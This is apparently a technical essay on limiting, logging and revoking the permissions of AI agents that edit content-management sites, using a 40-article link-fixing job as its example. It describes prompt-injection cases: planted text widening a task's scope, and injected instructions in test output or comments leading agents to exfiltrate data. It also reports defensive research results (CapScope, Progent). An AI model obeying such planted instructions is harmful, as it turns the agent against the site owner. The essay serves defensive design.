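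Object capabilities offer a stricter way to write the grant. The agent would receive 40 unforgeable references, each allowing changes to the links in one article, and would have no way to refer to any other article. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach throughout. They also point out that a reference to something as broad as a whole email service would still give an agent too much authority. A list of permitted article numbers should protect the other articles about as well, provided every CMS tool checks it on every call.

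### Drafts, live articles and deletion

If a person can review a draft before anyone else sees it, letting an agent write drafts seems safer than letting it publish. But the 40 articles are already published, and the effect of editing them depends on the CMS.

When an agent saves an edit to a published article in WordPress, the live page changes immediately, even if the agent lacks `publish_posts`. WordPress normally keeps earlier versions, so the administrator can restore one, but visitors see any mistake until she does.

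Drupal also updates the live page immediately by default. With its Content Moderation module, a site can keep the published version online while somebody works on a new draft. EmDash does this without an extra module. Edits to a published item go into a draft, and the live version stays the same until somebody publishes it.

| Right | WordPress, for a published article | EmDash, for a published item |
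|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changes the live page at once | Changes a draft |
| Publish | Not needed to change an article that is already live | Puts the current draft on the live site |
| Delete | Covers both the trash and permanent deletion | Covers both, but the item must go to the trash first |

EmDash's design would suit the link-fixing job well. The agent could prepare 40 drafts, and the administrator could use the tool that compares each draft with the live version before publishing it, so she would have to read only the changed links. But the `content:write` scope is so broad that a token that lets the agent prepare the drafts also lets it publish them.

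A separate grant could allow only some of the tools under that scope, but it would have to cover their arguments as well. If the administrator allows `content_update` but not `content_publish`, the agent can still publish by setting the `status` argument of `content_update` to "published". It can also use `content_schedule`, which publishes an item at a later time. To prevent publishing, the administrator has to leave out `content_schedule` too and forbid the agent from setting `status`.

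The grant should also protect colleagues' unfinished work. EmDash publishes the current draft as a whole, so if an editor has half rewritten one of the 40 articles, publishing the repaired link could also publish her unfinished text. Another tool, `content_discard_draft`, would throw her changes away. To help protect such work, EmDash gives each item a revision token that an agent can send back with its update to detect a conflicting change. Sending the token is optional, so the grant should require it.

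On a WordPress site, the agent can submit a list of proposed replacements for a similar review, and the CMS applies them only after the administrator approves them. *Agent Abilities for MCP* has an optional mode that forces content to draft status, which is useful for new articles. Anyone who uses it on published articles should test it first, because changing a live article to a draft takes it off the site.

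Permission checks can also force an administrator to grant more than she wants to. The plugin *Enable Abilities for MCP* lists `publish_posts` as the permission required to create a post. If this also applies to drafts, an administrator who wants an agent to write drafts for review has to let it publish as well.

A grant should list deletion as its own entry and separate moving an item to the trash from deleting it permanently. *Agent Abilities for MCP* sends deleted items to the trash where an ability supports this. The link-fixing agent needs neither right, but withholding both protects the articles only if the agent's editing tool is narrow, because an agent that can replace an article's whole text can leave the article blank.

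## How are scope and expiry stored, checked and revoked?

The CMS should keep each grant as a record in its own database and read that record every time the agent calls a tool. The administrator can then end the grant by changing one field. If the limits exist only in the agent's instructions, or in a token the agent already holds, her change may take effect too late or not at all.

### The grant record

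This is how a CMS might store the grant for the 40 articles. The field names are invented, and the list of articles is shortened.

```
{
  "grant_id": "g-2041",
  "version": 1,
  "task_id": "fix-links-december",
  "user_id": 7,
  "agent_id": "link-fixer",
  "credential_id": "c-318",
  "approved_by": 7,
  "issued_at": "2026-12-14T13:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-14T17:00:00Z",
  "revoked_at": null,
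  "articles": [101, 102, 103, ..., 140],
  "tools": {
    "list-links": {},
    "check-address": { "domains": "already linked" },
    "replace-link": {
      "new_address": "https, same domain, working",
      "max_calls": 100,
      "calls_used": 0
    }
  }
}
```

The `user_id` field identifies the person whose permissions set the ceiling, and `approved_by` identifies whoever approved the grant. Here they are the same person. If an editor approved a grant that an author requested, the author's permissions would still set the ceiling. The task has its own identifier because it may need a second grant, for example if the agent runs out of time and the administrator lets it continue the next day.

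The `revoked_at` and `calls_used` fields can change while the agent is working, so any copy of the record soon goes out of date. The version number goes up whenever somebody changes what the grant allows. Dates and times are in universal time, which avoids faults like the one that gave a WordPress tester in Melbourne an expiry date a day early.

### Why the agent can't hold its own grant

Telling the agent its limits helps it plan around them. But the agent's copy of those limits can't enforce them, because an attacker's text reaches the model through the same input. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish information that helps an agent choose within a grant from a decision that widens the grant. For example, a linked page might contain the sentence "this task now covers articles 1 to 500". Even if this misleads the model,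 the record in the database still lists 40 articles.

A long task also gives the agent more chances to lose track. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent's summary of its earlier work can obscure what somebody approved.

The same applies to approvals in the chat window. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), states that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. If the administrator types "yes, do article 141 as well", her AI application should send the request to the CMS, which asks her to confirm it and then updates the record.

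Kasselman and colleagues also rule out giving the language model any credentials, since a prompt injection could make it reveal them. The program that runs the model should add the credential to each request instead.

The CMS should find the grant through the credential, which the model never sees. It can't attach the grant to the agent's MCP connection, because Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in its July revision and each request now has to include its own context. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a reference, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. But the model fills in tool arguments, so it could send the number of a different grant.

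### Checking a call

In the following pseudocode, `refuse` stops the call and writes the reason to the log.

```
for each tool call:
    credential = authenticate(request)
    if credential is invalid:                refuse

    grant = find the grant for this credential
    if there is no grant:                    refuse
    if grant.revoked_at is set:              refuse
    if now >= grant.expires_at:              refuse

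    user    = load grant.user_id, with current permissions
    profile = load the profile of grant.agent_id
    if user may not do this to this article: refuse
    if profile doesn't allow this operation: refuse

    if tool is not in grant.tools:           refuse
    if article is not in grant.articles:     refuse
    if arguments break the tool's limits:    refuse, or ask the user

    reserve one call from the tool's limit
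    result = run the tool with exactly these arguments
    log the call and the result
```

Because the CMS loads the user's current permissions on every call, a demotion at 15:00 takes effect on the agent's next call.

Reserving the call before running the tool matters when two copies of the agent work at once. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item but passes the job to two helpers, each of which buys one. Similarly, if two copies of the link-fixing agent read "99 calls used" at the same moment, both could go ahead and exceed the limit. The CMS has to check the limit and reserve the call in one indivisible step.

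After a timeout, the agent may not know whether its last call worked. Repeating a link replacement does no harm because the old address is already gone, but repeating "create article" can produce two articles. Ordinary programs avoid this by sending the same identifier with each retry, so the service can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead rewrite its request or switch tools, so the identifier no longer matches.

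To keep the approval tied to "exactly these arguments", Silverlock recommends freezing the complete request before the check and then executing that frozen request. Otherwise a later step could change the address after the CMS has approved it.

### Where the check fits in WordPress

A plugin could add most of this to WordPress, which lets plugins run their own code at fixed points called hooks. The source code of `wp_authenticate_application_password` contains two useful hooks. When an agent logs in, WordPress compares its application password with those stored for the user. If one matches, WordPress runs `wp_authenticate_application_password_errors`, where a plugin can look up the grant and reject the login if the grant has expired or been revoked. If no plugin rejects the login, WordPress runs `application_password_did_authenticate`, which passes on the password's stored record, including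 its unique ID.

Later in the same request, a plugin can get that ID by calling WordPress' *rest_get_authenticated_app_password* function, which returns nothing if the request didn't use an application password.

The plugin can then use a hook to remove some of the user's permissions for a single check, without changing the user's role. According to WordPress' *user_has_cap*, the hook of that name receives the user's permissions, the permission that the code is checking and usually the object's ID.

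The object ID lets the plugin enforce a limit that WordPress's own permissions can't express. Suppose the agent tries to change article 141:

1. The tool asks WordPress whether the user may `edit_post` number 141.
2. WordPress works out which permissions this requires. For another person's published article, they include `edit_others_posts`.
3. The plugin finds that 141 isn't in the grant and removes `edit_others_posts` from the list.
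4. WordPress refuses, because WordPress' *WP_User::has_cap* requires every permission on its list and one is missing.

This works only if the tool checks permission for a particular article. If its developer checked `edit_others_posts` in general, the plugin can't determine which article the agent is trying to edit. The hook also doesn't receive the new link address, so the tool has to check that itself. Super administrators bypass this hook, so the plugin needs the `map_meta_cap` filter for them.

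WordPress may check another user's permissions during the agent's request, so the plugin should narrow only the logged-in user's permissions. An agent on the same computer as the site may connect without an application password. The plugin would then find no ID and could treat the agent as a person using a browser, so the site should either disable that route or give it its own grant.

### Where it fits in Drupal

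Drupal calculates a user's permissions from a set of access policies. According to Drupal's *Access policy API*, a policy can grant or revoke permissions based on almost anything about the request, such as the user, the page address or the time of day. Policies can add permissions in a first phase. A second phase, `alterPermissions`, runs after they have all finished, so a policy that limits the agent would remove the agent's excess permissions there.

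Drupal caches the permissions it calculates and reuses them for later requests with the same characteristics, so they can outlast the grant they were based on. The documentation gives the example of a policy that lets users "talk like a pirate" on Pirate Day. According to a comment in the code, a real version should limit the cache to the seconds left until midnight. If the link-fixing agent's grant expires at 17:00, Drupal should likewise cache permissions calculated at 16:00 for no more than 3,600 seconds. The CMS also has to clear the cached permissions if the administrator revokes the grant sooner.

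Drupal doesn't let code change a user's permissions once it has built them for a request, and an agent that runs inside Drupal may make several tool calls during one request. If a grant expires at 17:00 and the request starts at 16:59, the agent keeps its permissions until the request ends, even if that is after 17:00. The tools should therefore check whether the grant has expired or been revoked, and leave only the permissions to the access policy.

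Drupal's *Simple OAuth* module, already used by a reported 20,300 sites, handles scopes for agents that connect from outside. Bogdanovic (2025), in *Issue #3507450*, proposed code that turns these scopes into an access policy, and the module's page now lists a release with access policy support. Under the proposed code, a request has a permission only if both the token's scopes and the user's own permissions include it. If the token has no user, only the scopes count, so no user's permissions limit what an unattended agent can do.

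Bogdanovic's code caches permissions by scope names, so two tokens with the same scopes share a result. A grant policy would have to cache by grant number, or an agent whose grant ends at 17:00 could share permissions with one whose grant lasts until Friday.

Bugs in the module have let tokens exceed their users' roles and their own scopes. In an old bug report on Drupal's tracker, a user named Jenny was only an author, but her token also gave her the roles of "banker" and "cobbler". A security advisory from Drupal (2025) warned that version 6.0.0 didn't properly apply scopes to pages that check a user's role instead of her permissions, so a narrow token could open such a page if its user had the role. Version 6.0.7 fixed this.

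Scopes can also block legitimate work. The Drop Times' *Matt Glaman Examines OAuth Scope and Permission Mismatch in Drupal* describes how administrative permissions such as `bypass node access` override more detailed checks when a person is logged in, but behave differently through OAuth. Suppose a user can edit articles only because she has `bypass node access`, and her agent's token contains only the ordinary permission to edit articles. If the agent gets only the permissions that appear on both lists, it gets none. The pseudocode avoids this by checking whether the user may edit the article, then separately whether the grant allows it, instead of comparing permission names.

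### A stored scope or a signed one

Some systems write the scope into the token instead of looking it up. The server that issues the token signs it, and any service with the server's public key can confirm that nobody has altered it. The service doesn't need to contact that server, which is useful when a company has many services in different places.

| | Scope in the CMS's database | Scope inside a signed token |
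|---|---|---|
| Work on each call | Look up the grant | Check the signature and expiry time |
| Somebody revokes the grant | The next call fails | Calls succeed until the token expires |
| The user loses a permission | The next call reflects it | The token keeps the old permission |
| Limit of 100 calls | The CMS counts them | The token can't count them |

A service can also ask the issuer whether a token is still active, which OAuth calls introspection. Kasselman and colleagues support both methods, but calling the issuer removes much of the speed advantage of a signed token.

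A fast agent can make many edits after an administrator revokes its grant but before its token expires. The number of edits is the agent's speed multiplied by the time left on the token. At two edits a second, a token valid for 300 seconds allows up to 600 more edits, and one valid for an hour allows up to 7,200. The agent can reach these maximums if the administrator revokes the grant just after it receives a new token. If she revokes it at a random moment, the average is half as many, or 300 and 3,600 edits.

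The link-fixing agent could make one edit to each of its 40 articles in 20 seconds, so even a five-minute token would still be valid after the job was done. At that rate, the limit of 100 replacements would stop a runaway agent after 50 seconds, provided the CMS counts them.

A token can also omit limits the user set. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a token that permits sending mail. The mail service would accept that token even if the agent sent the summary to Bob, because the token doesn't specify the recipient. Similarly, a token whose scope is `edit-articles` doesn't specify which article the user allowed the agent to edit.

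For a CMS, the stored record is the better choice. WordPress already loads the user and her application passwords from its database when an agent logs in, so reading one more record should add little work. A site that needs signed tokens can use them to identify the agent and still look up the grant.

### When the login and the grant end at different times

The grant has an expiry time, and the credential the agent uses to log in may have one too. If the credential expires at 14:00 and the grant at 17:00, the agent needs a new credential to keep working after 14:00. If the grant expires first, the agent can still log in but can't do anything. The CMS has to make sure that renewing the credential never extends the grant.

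WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies, separates these times in its product *Agent Auth*. The product is for agents that a company builds into its own application. Its guide doesn't cover outside agents, so the product isn't a ready-made solution for an administrator who connects a commercial assistant to her website.

| What expires | Longest lifetime WorkOS allows |
|---|---|
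| Access token, which the agent sends with each request | 1 hour |
| Refresh token, which the company's server exchanges for a new access token | 60 days |
| The whole chain of sessions, however often it is renewed | 365 days |

For the link-fixing job, a developer could set the chain to four hours, from 13:00 to 17:00, and the access tokens to one hour. A token issued at 16:40 would expire at 17:00 instead of 17:40, and WorkOS would refuse any renewal after that. The agent can also start further sessions from its own token, but the same four-hour limit applies to them. If the developer left the chain at 365 days, the agent could keep renewing its hourly tokens for a year.

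WorkOS recalculates the agent's permissions at each renewal, so if the administrator loses a role just after one, her agent may keep the old permissions for up to an hour. WorkOS also refuses renewals once her own session ends, so logging out eventually stops the agent too.

Revoking a session in WorkOS cancels its refresh token, its access tokens and any sessions the agent started from it. But the access tokens are signed, and a service that checks only the signature would keep accepting them until they expire. A developer who wants revocation to take effect immediately has to look up the session's status.

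### Tokens bound to a key

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one from a log file can use it, as with an application password. RFC 9449, an internet standard known as DPoP, binds a token to a secret key. The agent's software uses the key to sign a short proof for every request, and a thief who has only the token can't produce that proof.

According to Silverlock, the proof covers the request's HTTP method and address, but not its body or the tool's arguments. MCP tool calls usually go to the same address and name the tool in the body, so the proof for replacing a link looks much like the proof for deleting a user. HTTP Message Signatures can also cover the body, and the version that Kasselman and colleagues describe requires the agent to sign a digest of the content.

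A key protects against stolen tokens but not against a deceived agent. If a comment on the website tricks the agent into changing the wrong link, the agent's own software signs the request and the proof is valid, so the CMS still has to check whether the grant allows the change.

### What the MCP and IETF documents settle

Authorization is still optional in the July revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), but a server that supports it must check that each token was issued for that server. For an agency with 20 client websites, this means a token for one site won't work on the others.

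The specification also describes what happens when a token's scope is too small. If an agent whose token only allows it to read articles tries to edit one, the server rejects the request and returns the scope required for the edit. The agent's software can then ask the user for a new token. This process is called step-up authorization. The software should request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs.

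Step-up requests are convenient, but they tend to expand an agent's access during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation presents them as support for long-running work that may need additional privileges. For the 40 articles, the CMS should treat a step-up request as a request for a new grant and ask the administrator to decide. Silverlock is stricter and would never widen a task's scope after it has started. MCP doesn't define limits on individual tools or their arguments, so the CMS has to set those.

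Work at the IETF is less settled. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. It requires credentials to expire and calls fixed API keys unsuitable for agents, a description that fits application passwords fairly well. But it is an individual draft that expires on 7 January 2027, and the IETF advises citing such drafts only as work in progress. The draft also leaves open how to translate a task like "fix the broken links" into a list of permissions. Silverlock mentions another unfinished draft, AAuth, which covers tool permissions and audit.

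The draft would help with revocation by letting services subscribe to security signals, which an identity provider can send when somebody disables a user or revokes a session. A service that receives a signal should discard its stored tokens or check its policy again. A single website with its own database doesn't need this, but a company that manages logins centrally may.

### What remains after the grant expires

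Expiry prevents new calls, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an agent schedules an article for Monday and its grant expires on Friday, the CMS may still publish the article. A queued job or an account that the agent created can also outlast the agent's access.

Zhou and Zhang explain why revoking a credential isn't enough. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service that carries it out can cancel it. If the request timed out, the administrator may not know whether it worked. Nobody can recall information that has reached an outside recipient.

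*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes checking an action again when it takes effect. Every change to an agent's authority gets a new number, and each queued action keeps the number that was current when the system approved it. In the paper's example, a trading agent's order enters a queue under number 41. Before a worker submits the order, the agent's trading limit shrinks and the number rises to 42. The worker rejects the order because the numbers no longer match, and the order then needs a fresh approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

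A CMS could do the same by storing the grant's number and version with every scheduled post and queued job, but it would need a different rule for expiry. An administrator who asks an agent to schedule next week's articles by 17:00 wants them to appear even though the grant will have expired. If she revokes the grant because the agent is misbehaving, she probably wants to stop the articles.

| What the agent left behind | Grant expired normally | Somebody revoked the grant |
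|---|---|---|
| Scheduled article | Publish it, if the grant allowed scheduling | Hold it for review |
| Queued job | Run it, if the user may still do this | Cancel it, or hold it for review |
| New user account | Keep it, if the task was to create it | Suspend it until somebody has checked it |
| Edited article | Keep the edit | List the edits so that somebody can restore earlier versions |

The CMS should also check the user's permissions when a scheduled action takes effect. If the user has left the company by then, a colleague should decide whether to publish the article.

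### What the log has to record

The CMS can hold or undo an agent's work only if it records which work the agent did. WordPress records when somebody last used an application password, but that doesn't connect a particular edit to an agent. Each log entry needs to include the user, the actor and the grant that allowed the action.

Earlier, a forty-first article lost two paragraphs at half past six and nobody could tell who had cut them. With a proper log, the administrator's colleagues could compare these entries:

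| | Agent's edit | Agent's refused call | Edit at half past six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05 | 17:01 | 18:30 |
| User | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator |
| Actor | link-fixer | link-fixer | Administrator |
| Login | Credential c-318 | Credential c-318 | Browser session |
| Grant | g-2041, version 1 | g-2041, version 1 | None |
| Operation | Replace link | Replace link | Edit text |
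| Object | Article 112 | Article 127 | Article 141 |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused: grant expired | Allowed |
| Saved version | 8801 | None | 8850 |

The administrator, or at least somebody using her browser, made the cut. If she lets an agent control that browser, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent acted, which is another reason to make agents use their own credentials.

Silverlock's list of fields also includes the component that made the decision and the outcome of the action. He separates reading from changing and deleting, because an agent that read 10,000 records is a different problem from one that altered them. The software that enforces the grant should write the log entries, since an attacker who can mislead the model can also make it misreport what it did. For the same reason, the grant should never let the agent edit the log.

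Developers should check which token claim identifies the user and which identifies the agent before copying them into a log. WorkOS, like Red Hat, puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of RFC 8693. Logging code written for the standard layout would record the agent as the user and the user as the actor. WorkOS also adds a `sub_profile` claim with the value `ai_agent`, which the CMS can use to distinguish the agent from the user.

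For the link-fixing job, the log should also keep the old and new addresses, so that someone can reverse a bad replacement without restoring the whole article. It doesn't need the agent's full conversation or the text of private articles. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a token's identifier or a hash of the token instead of the token itself, because anyone who stole the log could use the working tokens in it.

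## Who decides how much a task needs, and how well does it work?

The grant for the 40 articles involves many small decisions, such as which tools the agent gets, which addresses it may insert and how many calls it may make. An administrator can make these decisions for each job or reuse a previously reviewed template. Software can also derive the grant from her request, or the agent can start with very little and ask for more as it works. A CMS could combine these methods, but each fails in a different way.

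| How the grant is set | Who can make a mistake, and how | Can an attacker's text influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator writes it | She forgets something the job needs, or grants too much to avoid errors later | Not directly |
| She fills in a reviewed template | The template's author made it too wide or too narrow, or she enters the wrong articles | Not during the run |
| Software derives it from her request | The software misreads the request | Yes, if the software reads anything a stranger wrote |
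| The agent asks for more | The agent asks for too much, and whoever answers agrees | Yes, because the agent reads strangers' text before it asks |

### Writing a grant by hand or from a template

An administrator who writes a grant by hand knows the job, and no stranger's text influences what she grants, but the work is slow. Silverlock warns that people who write access policies may grant too much to avoid support tickets, and he considers it impractical to tune permissions for every run when an organisation has many short-lived agents.

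His Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, uses task templates. Somebody defines each template once, specifying, for example, that a bookkeeping agent may read three particular tables and post to one channel. Each run starts from that template, so the organisation needs one policy for each kind of task rather than one for each run.

On the administrator's website, a "fix broken links" template could set everything except the article numbers and the deadline, which she would fill in. The CMS would then apply her own permissions and the agent profile as usual. Somebody can review the template carefully when no job is waiting for it, but any mistake the reviewer misses recurs in every run. Silverlock describes a design and gives no test results, so it's unknown how often real templates grant too much or too little authority.

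Templates also don't help with a job that nobody has done before. For those, researchers have tried to let software write the grant.

### Setting the limit before the agent reads anything

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, a system for agents that repair program code. It works in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate call to a language model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files the job will need and which commands it will run.
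2. Ordinary code checks this prediction, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it.
3. A coordinating agent divides the work among helpers. One runs the tests, another edits the code, and a third checks the result. Each helper gets a share of the ceiling, and CapScope drops anything a helper asks for beyond it.
4. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. It stores these permissions where the model can't change them.

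CapScope fixes the ceiling before any agent reads the file containing a planted instruction, so the instruction can't widen it. File names are a possible gap because the model sees them, and Bouras and colleagues didn't test attacks through them. A CMS would have the same gap if it showed the software a list of article titles, because contributors write their own titles, so it would be safer to show article numbers instead.

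The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places, such as a code comment or test output. The instruction was to do something that would be normal in another job, such as writing to a project file. The model was Qwen3.5-flash, and each setup ran 75 times.

| Setup | Repairs completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
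|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One grant for the task, shared by all agents | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with a separate share for each agent | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks relied on ordinary actions that weren't on it. The shared grant helped somewhat, but the repair required permission to edit code, so every agent had it, including the one that read the poisoned test output. Under CapScope, that agent could read files and run tests but couldn't edit code.

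The three remaining attacks all came through a file of instructions for agents. Bouras and colleagues say such failures can happen because a helper has more authority than its work requires, or because the planted text influences how the coordinating agent describes the work it assigns.

Seven repairs failed under CapScope, compared with three without limits. Two were wrongful denials, in which the ceiling left out permission to edit the code that needed repair. In two others, a helper without editing rights found the right fix, but the fix never reached a helper that had them. The last three ended with working code but ran out of time.

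The link-fixing job most closely resembles the shared grant, since one agent both reads strangers' pages and edits articles. CapScope's much better result came from separating those two activities. The administrator could do this with two agents, one that checks outside pages but can't edit, and another that replaces links but never opens outside pages. The second agent would still act on the first one's suggestions, so its grant would need the same limits on new addresses.

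### How often software picks the right permissions

Noyan tested only the choice of permissions, without running an agent. His dataset has 600 invented office tasks for six departments of a fictional company. Each task is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. He used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing.

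He compared three programs. The first is a simple statistical model that uses the words and word pairs in the request. The second is Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model that he gave six examples. The third is RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that he trained on the 500 tasks and that a company can run on its own computers.

| | Word-based model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
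|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that got at least one unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied at least one permission they needed | 43% | 11% | 21% |

Of the two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted permissions more readily than RoBERTa-large. Noyan could make RoBERTa-large stricter by requiring more confidence before it granted a permission. Wrongful denials occurred in 27% of tasks at the strictest setting and 16% at the loosest, but at the loosest setting the model also granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

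Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten permissions it grants are necessary. Neither language model met both conditions at any setting. He came closer by using a fixed list to decide about email outside the company, which cut RoBERTa-large's wrongful denials from 21% to 18%.

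Noyan reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the "attack surface", while limits based on the department alone removed 27.9%. He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk and compared the total with that of an agent that has all 15 permissions. The score rises with every permission removed, including necessary ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The full system denied at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks.

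The percentage also doesn't measure how often attacks are prevented, because all 600 tasks are harmless and no attacker took part. Noyan acknowledges that the program "will faithfully over-grant" if an attacker changes the task description. A request that the administrator types herself is fairly safe, but if she forwards a reader's email and writes "please deal with this", the reader has written part of the task description.

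The full system also had three rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. When RoBERTa-large chose the permissions, the rules changed nothing. When Noyan removed RoBERTa-large and applied the rules to each department's full set of permissions, they blocked between 6% and 31% of the legitimate tasks in three departments. The analysts lost web access in 28 of their 90 tasks because their department may also read uploaded files, although none of those 28 tasks involved reading one.

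Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive data, and it made up a quarter of RoBERTa-large's unnecessary grants. He expects splitting such permissions to help more than improving the program. WordPress's `edit_others_posts` is also too coarse, however accurately a program grants it.

### Letting the agent ask for more

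Sometimes nobody can know at the start what a job will need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The request doesn't reveal what those tasks are. Their system, Progent, handles it like this:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which only lets the agent search for Alice's email.
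2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a policy that adds the tools for this.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the two policies. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes that messages may go only to that name. This takes options away, so Progent applies it immediately.
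5. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the email tool, the solver recognises another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent applies a new policy automatically only when the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. This comparison is exact and doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Whoever approves other changes still has a difficult decision, because Alice's request and the attacker's both arrive in an email.

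Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

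Automatically refusing every expansion of the agent's authority was slightly safer than approving every one. The Progent paper reports that the agent succeeded at its real tasks about as often with Progent as before.

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any outside content. This agrees with CapScope's design. It also suggests that a CMS could get much of the benefit without letting agents ask for more authority, as long as the request contains enough information to write the policy. A request like "Fix the broken links in these 40 articles" contains most of the information needed.

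On a second test with ten other kinds of agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools. Handwritten rules brought the rate to zero, but the people who wrote them used extra knowledge about which tools to trust.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing policies by hand as error-prone, and warns that planted text may lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver's check helps with the second problem only if the approver sometimes refuses. Better models also leave fewer attacks for Progent to stop. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

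### Putting a price on extra access

In their October 2026 paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose limiting an agent's extra access with a budget that slowly refills. The agent always has a small baseline of access, which doesn't use the budget. It can temporarily get more, up to a limit set by its owner, but every minute of extra access draws down the budget. The extra access ends when its time runs out or the budget reaches zero.

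The price per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, an agent may never combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside. The factor is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

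Suppose a coding agent that has read public comments needs to repair a public project. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, which uses 9 units. It then adds write access. With s at 3 and the weights adding up to 4, the rate is 12 units a minute, and a small surcharge for repeated requests raises it to 14. Six minutes at that rate use 84 units, bringing the total for the repair to 93. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. The agent can see these rates and, in principle, choose the plan that uses fewer units.

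In a second example, a planted comment tells the agent to copy its user's private projects and publish them. The agent borrows access to one private project a minute, and the charge against its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget can't cover a ninth project. The owner gets a single question about 22 private projects, which looks very odd for an agent that was supposed to summarise comments. The budget runs out soon afterwards, and the agent loses access to the eight projects it had borrowed. The researchers point out that the fixed rule against the forbidden combination, not the budget, prevented the publication.

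These figures come from a short simulation using values the researchers chose for illustration. They did not test the scheme with a language model or compare it with a baseline in an experiment, so there are no results for attack success, task completion or wrongful denials. The first question on their research agenda is whether agents would respond to the prices.

The experiment with privilege labels on tools tested part of this, but without a budget. Parkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B completed 90.4% of its tasks, instead of 96.0%, when it had both the labels and a least-privilege instruction. For a single website, a price list seems unnecessarily complicated, since a fixed limit of 100 replacements is easier to set and understand.

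### What the tests imply for a CMS

None of these tests of automatic scoping involved a CMS. Noyan used office tasks, CapScope used Python code repair, and Progent's main test covered banking, travel, chat and office work. The closest scenario is a simulated one about publishing a single article, in the tool-selection experiments. Those experiments measured which tools the agent chose, not which permissions the software granted.

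The mechanisms should also work on a CMS, which can check the name and arguments of a tool call as Progent does and set the limits before the agent opens an article. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a CMS, because they depend on how clearly people phrase their requests, how finely the system divides its permissions and how much an attack resembles normal work.

The last of these could make a CMS harder to protect. When Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with a shared grant, the shared grant let many attacks through because the harmful edit and the useful one needed the same permission. On a website, adding a fraudulent link and repairing a broken one are both edits to an article, so a grant that only allows an agent to "edit articles" might have the same weakness. A grant that names articles and limits addresses should do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

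### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose the 40 articles contain 60 broken links. For 45 of them, the agent can find the right page on the same domain. Another 12 pages have moved to a different domain, and three no longer exist. The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of four grants:

| What the grant allows | Links fixed | Questions for the administrator | The worst a deceived agent could do |
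|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the same domain only | 45 | 0 | Point broken links at the wrong page on the same domain |
| The same, with other domains held for approval | 57 | 12 | The same, plus any bad address she approves |
| Any working `https` address | 57 | 0 | Point all 60 broken links at an attacker's site |
| Editing any article on the site | 57 | 0 | Rewrite every article |

With the first grant, the agent leaves 12 repairable links broken. With the second, it fixes them but has to ask the administrator 12 questions. The two wider grants remove the need for those questions but don't let the agent fix any more links, and they greatly increase the damage it could do.

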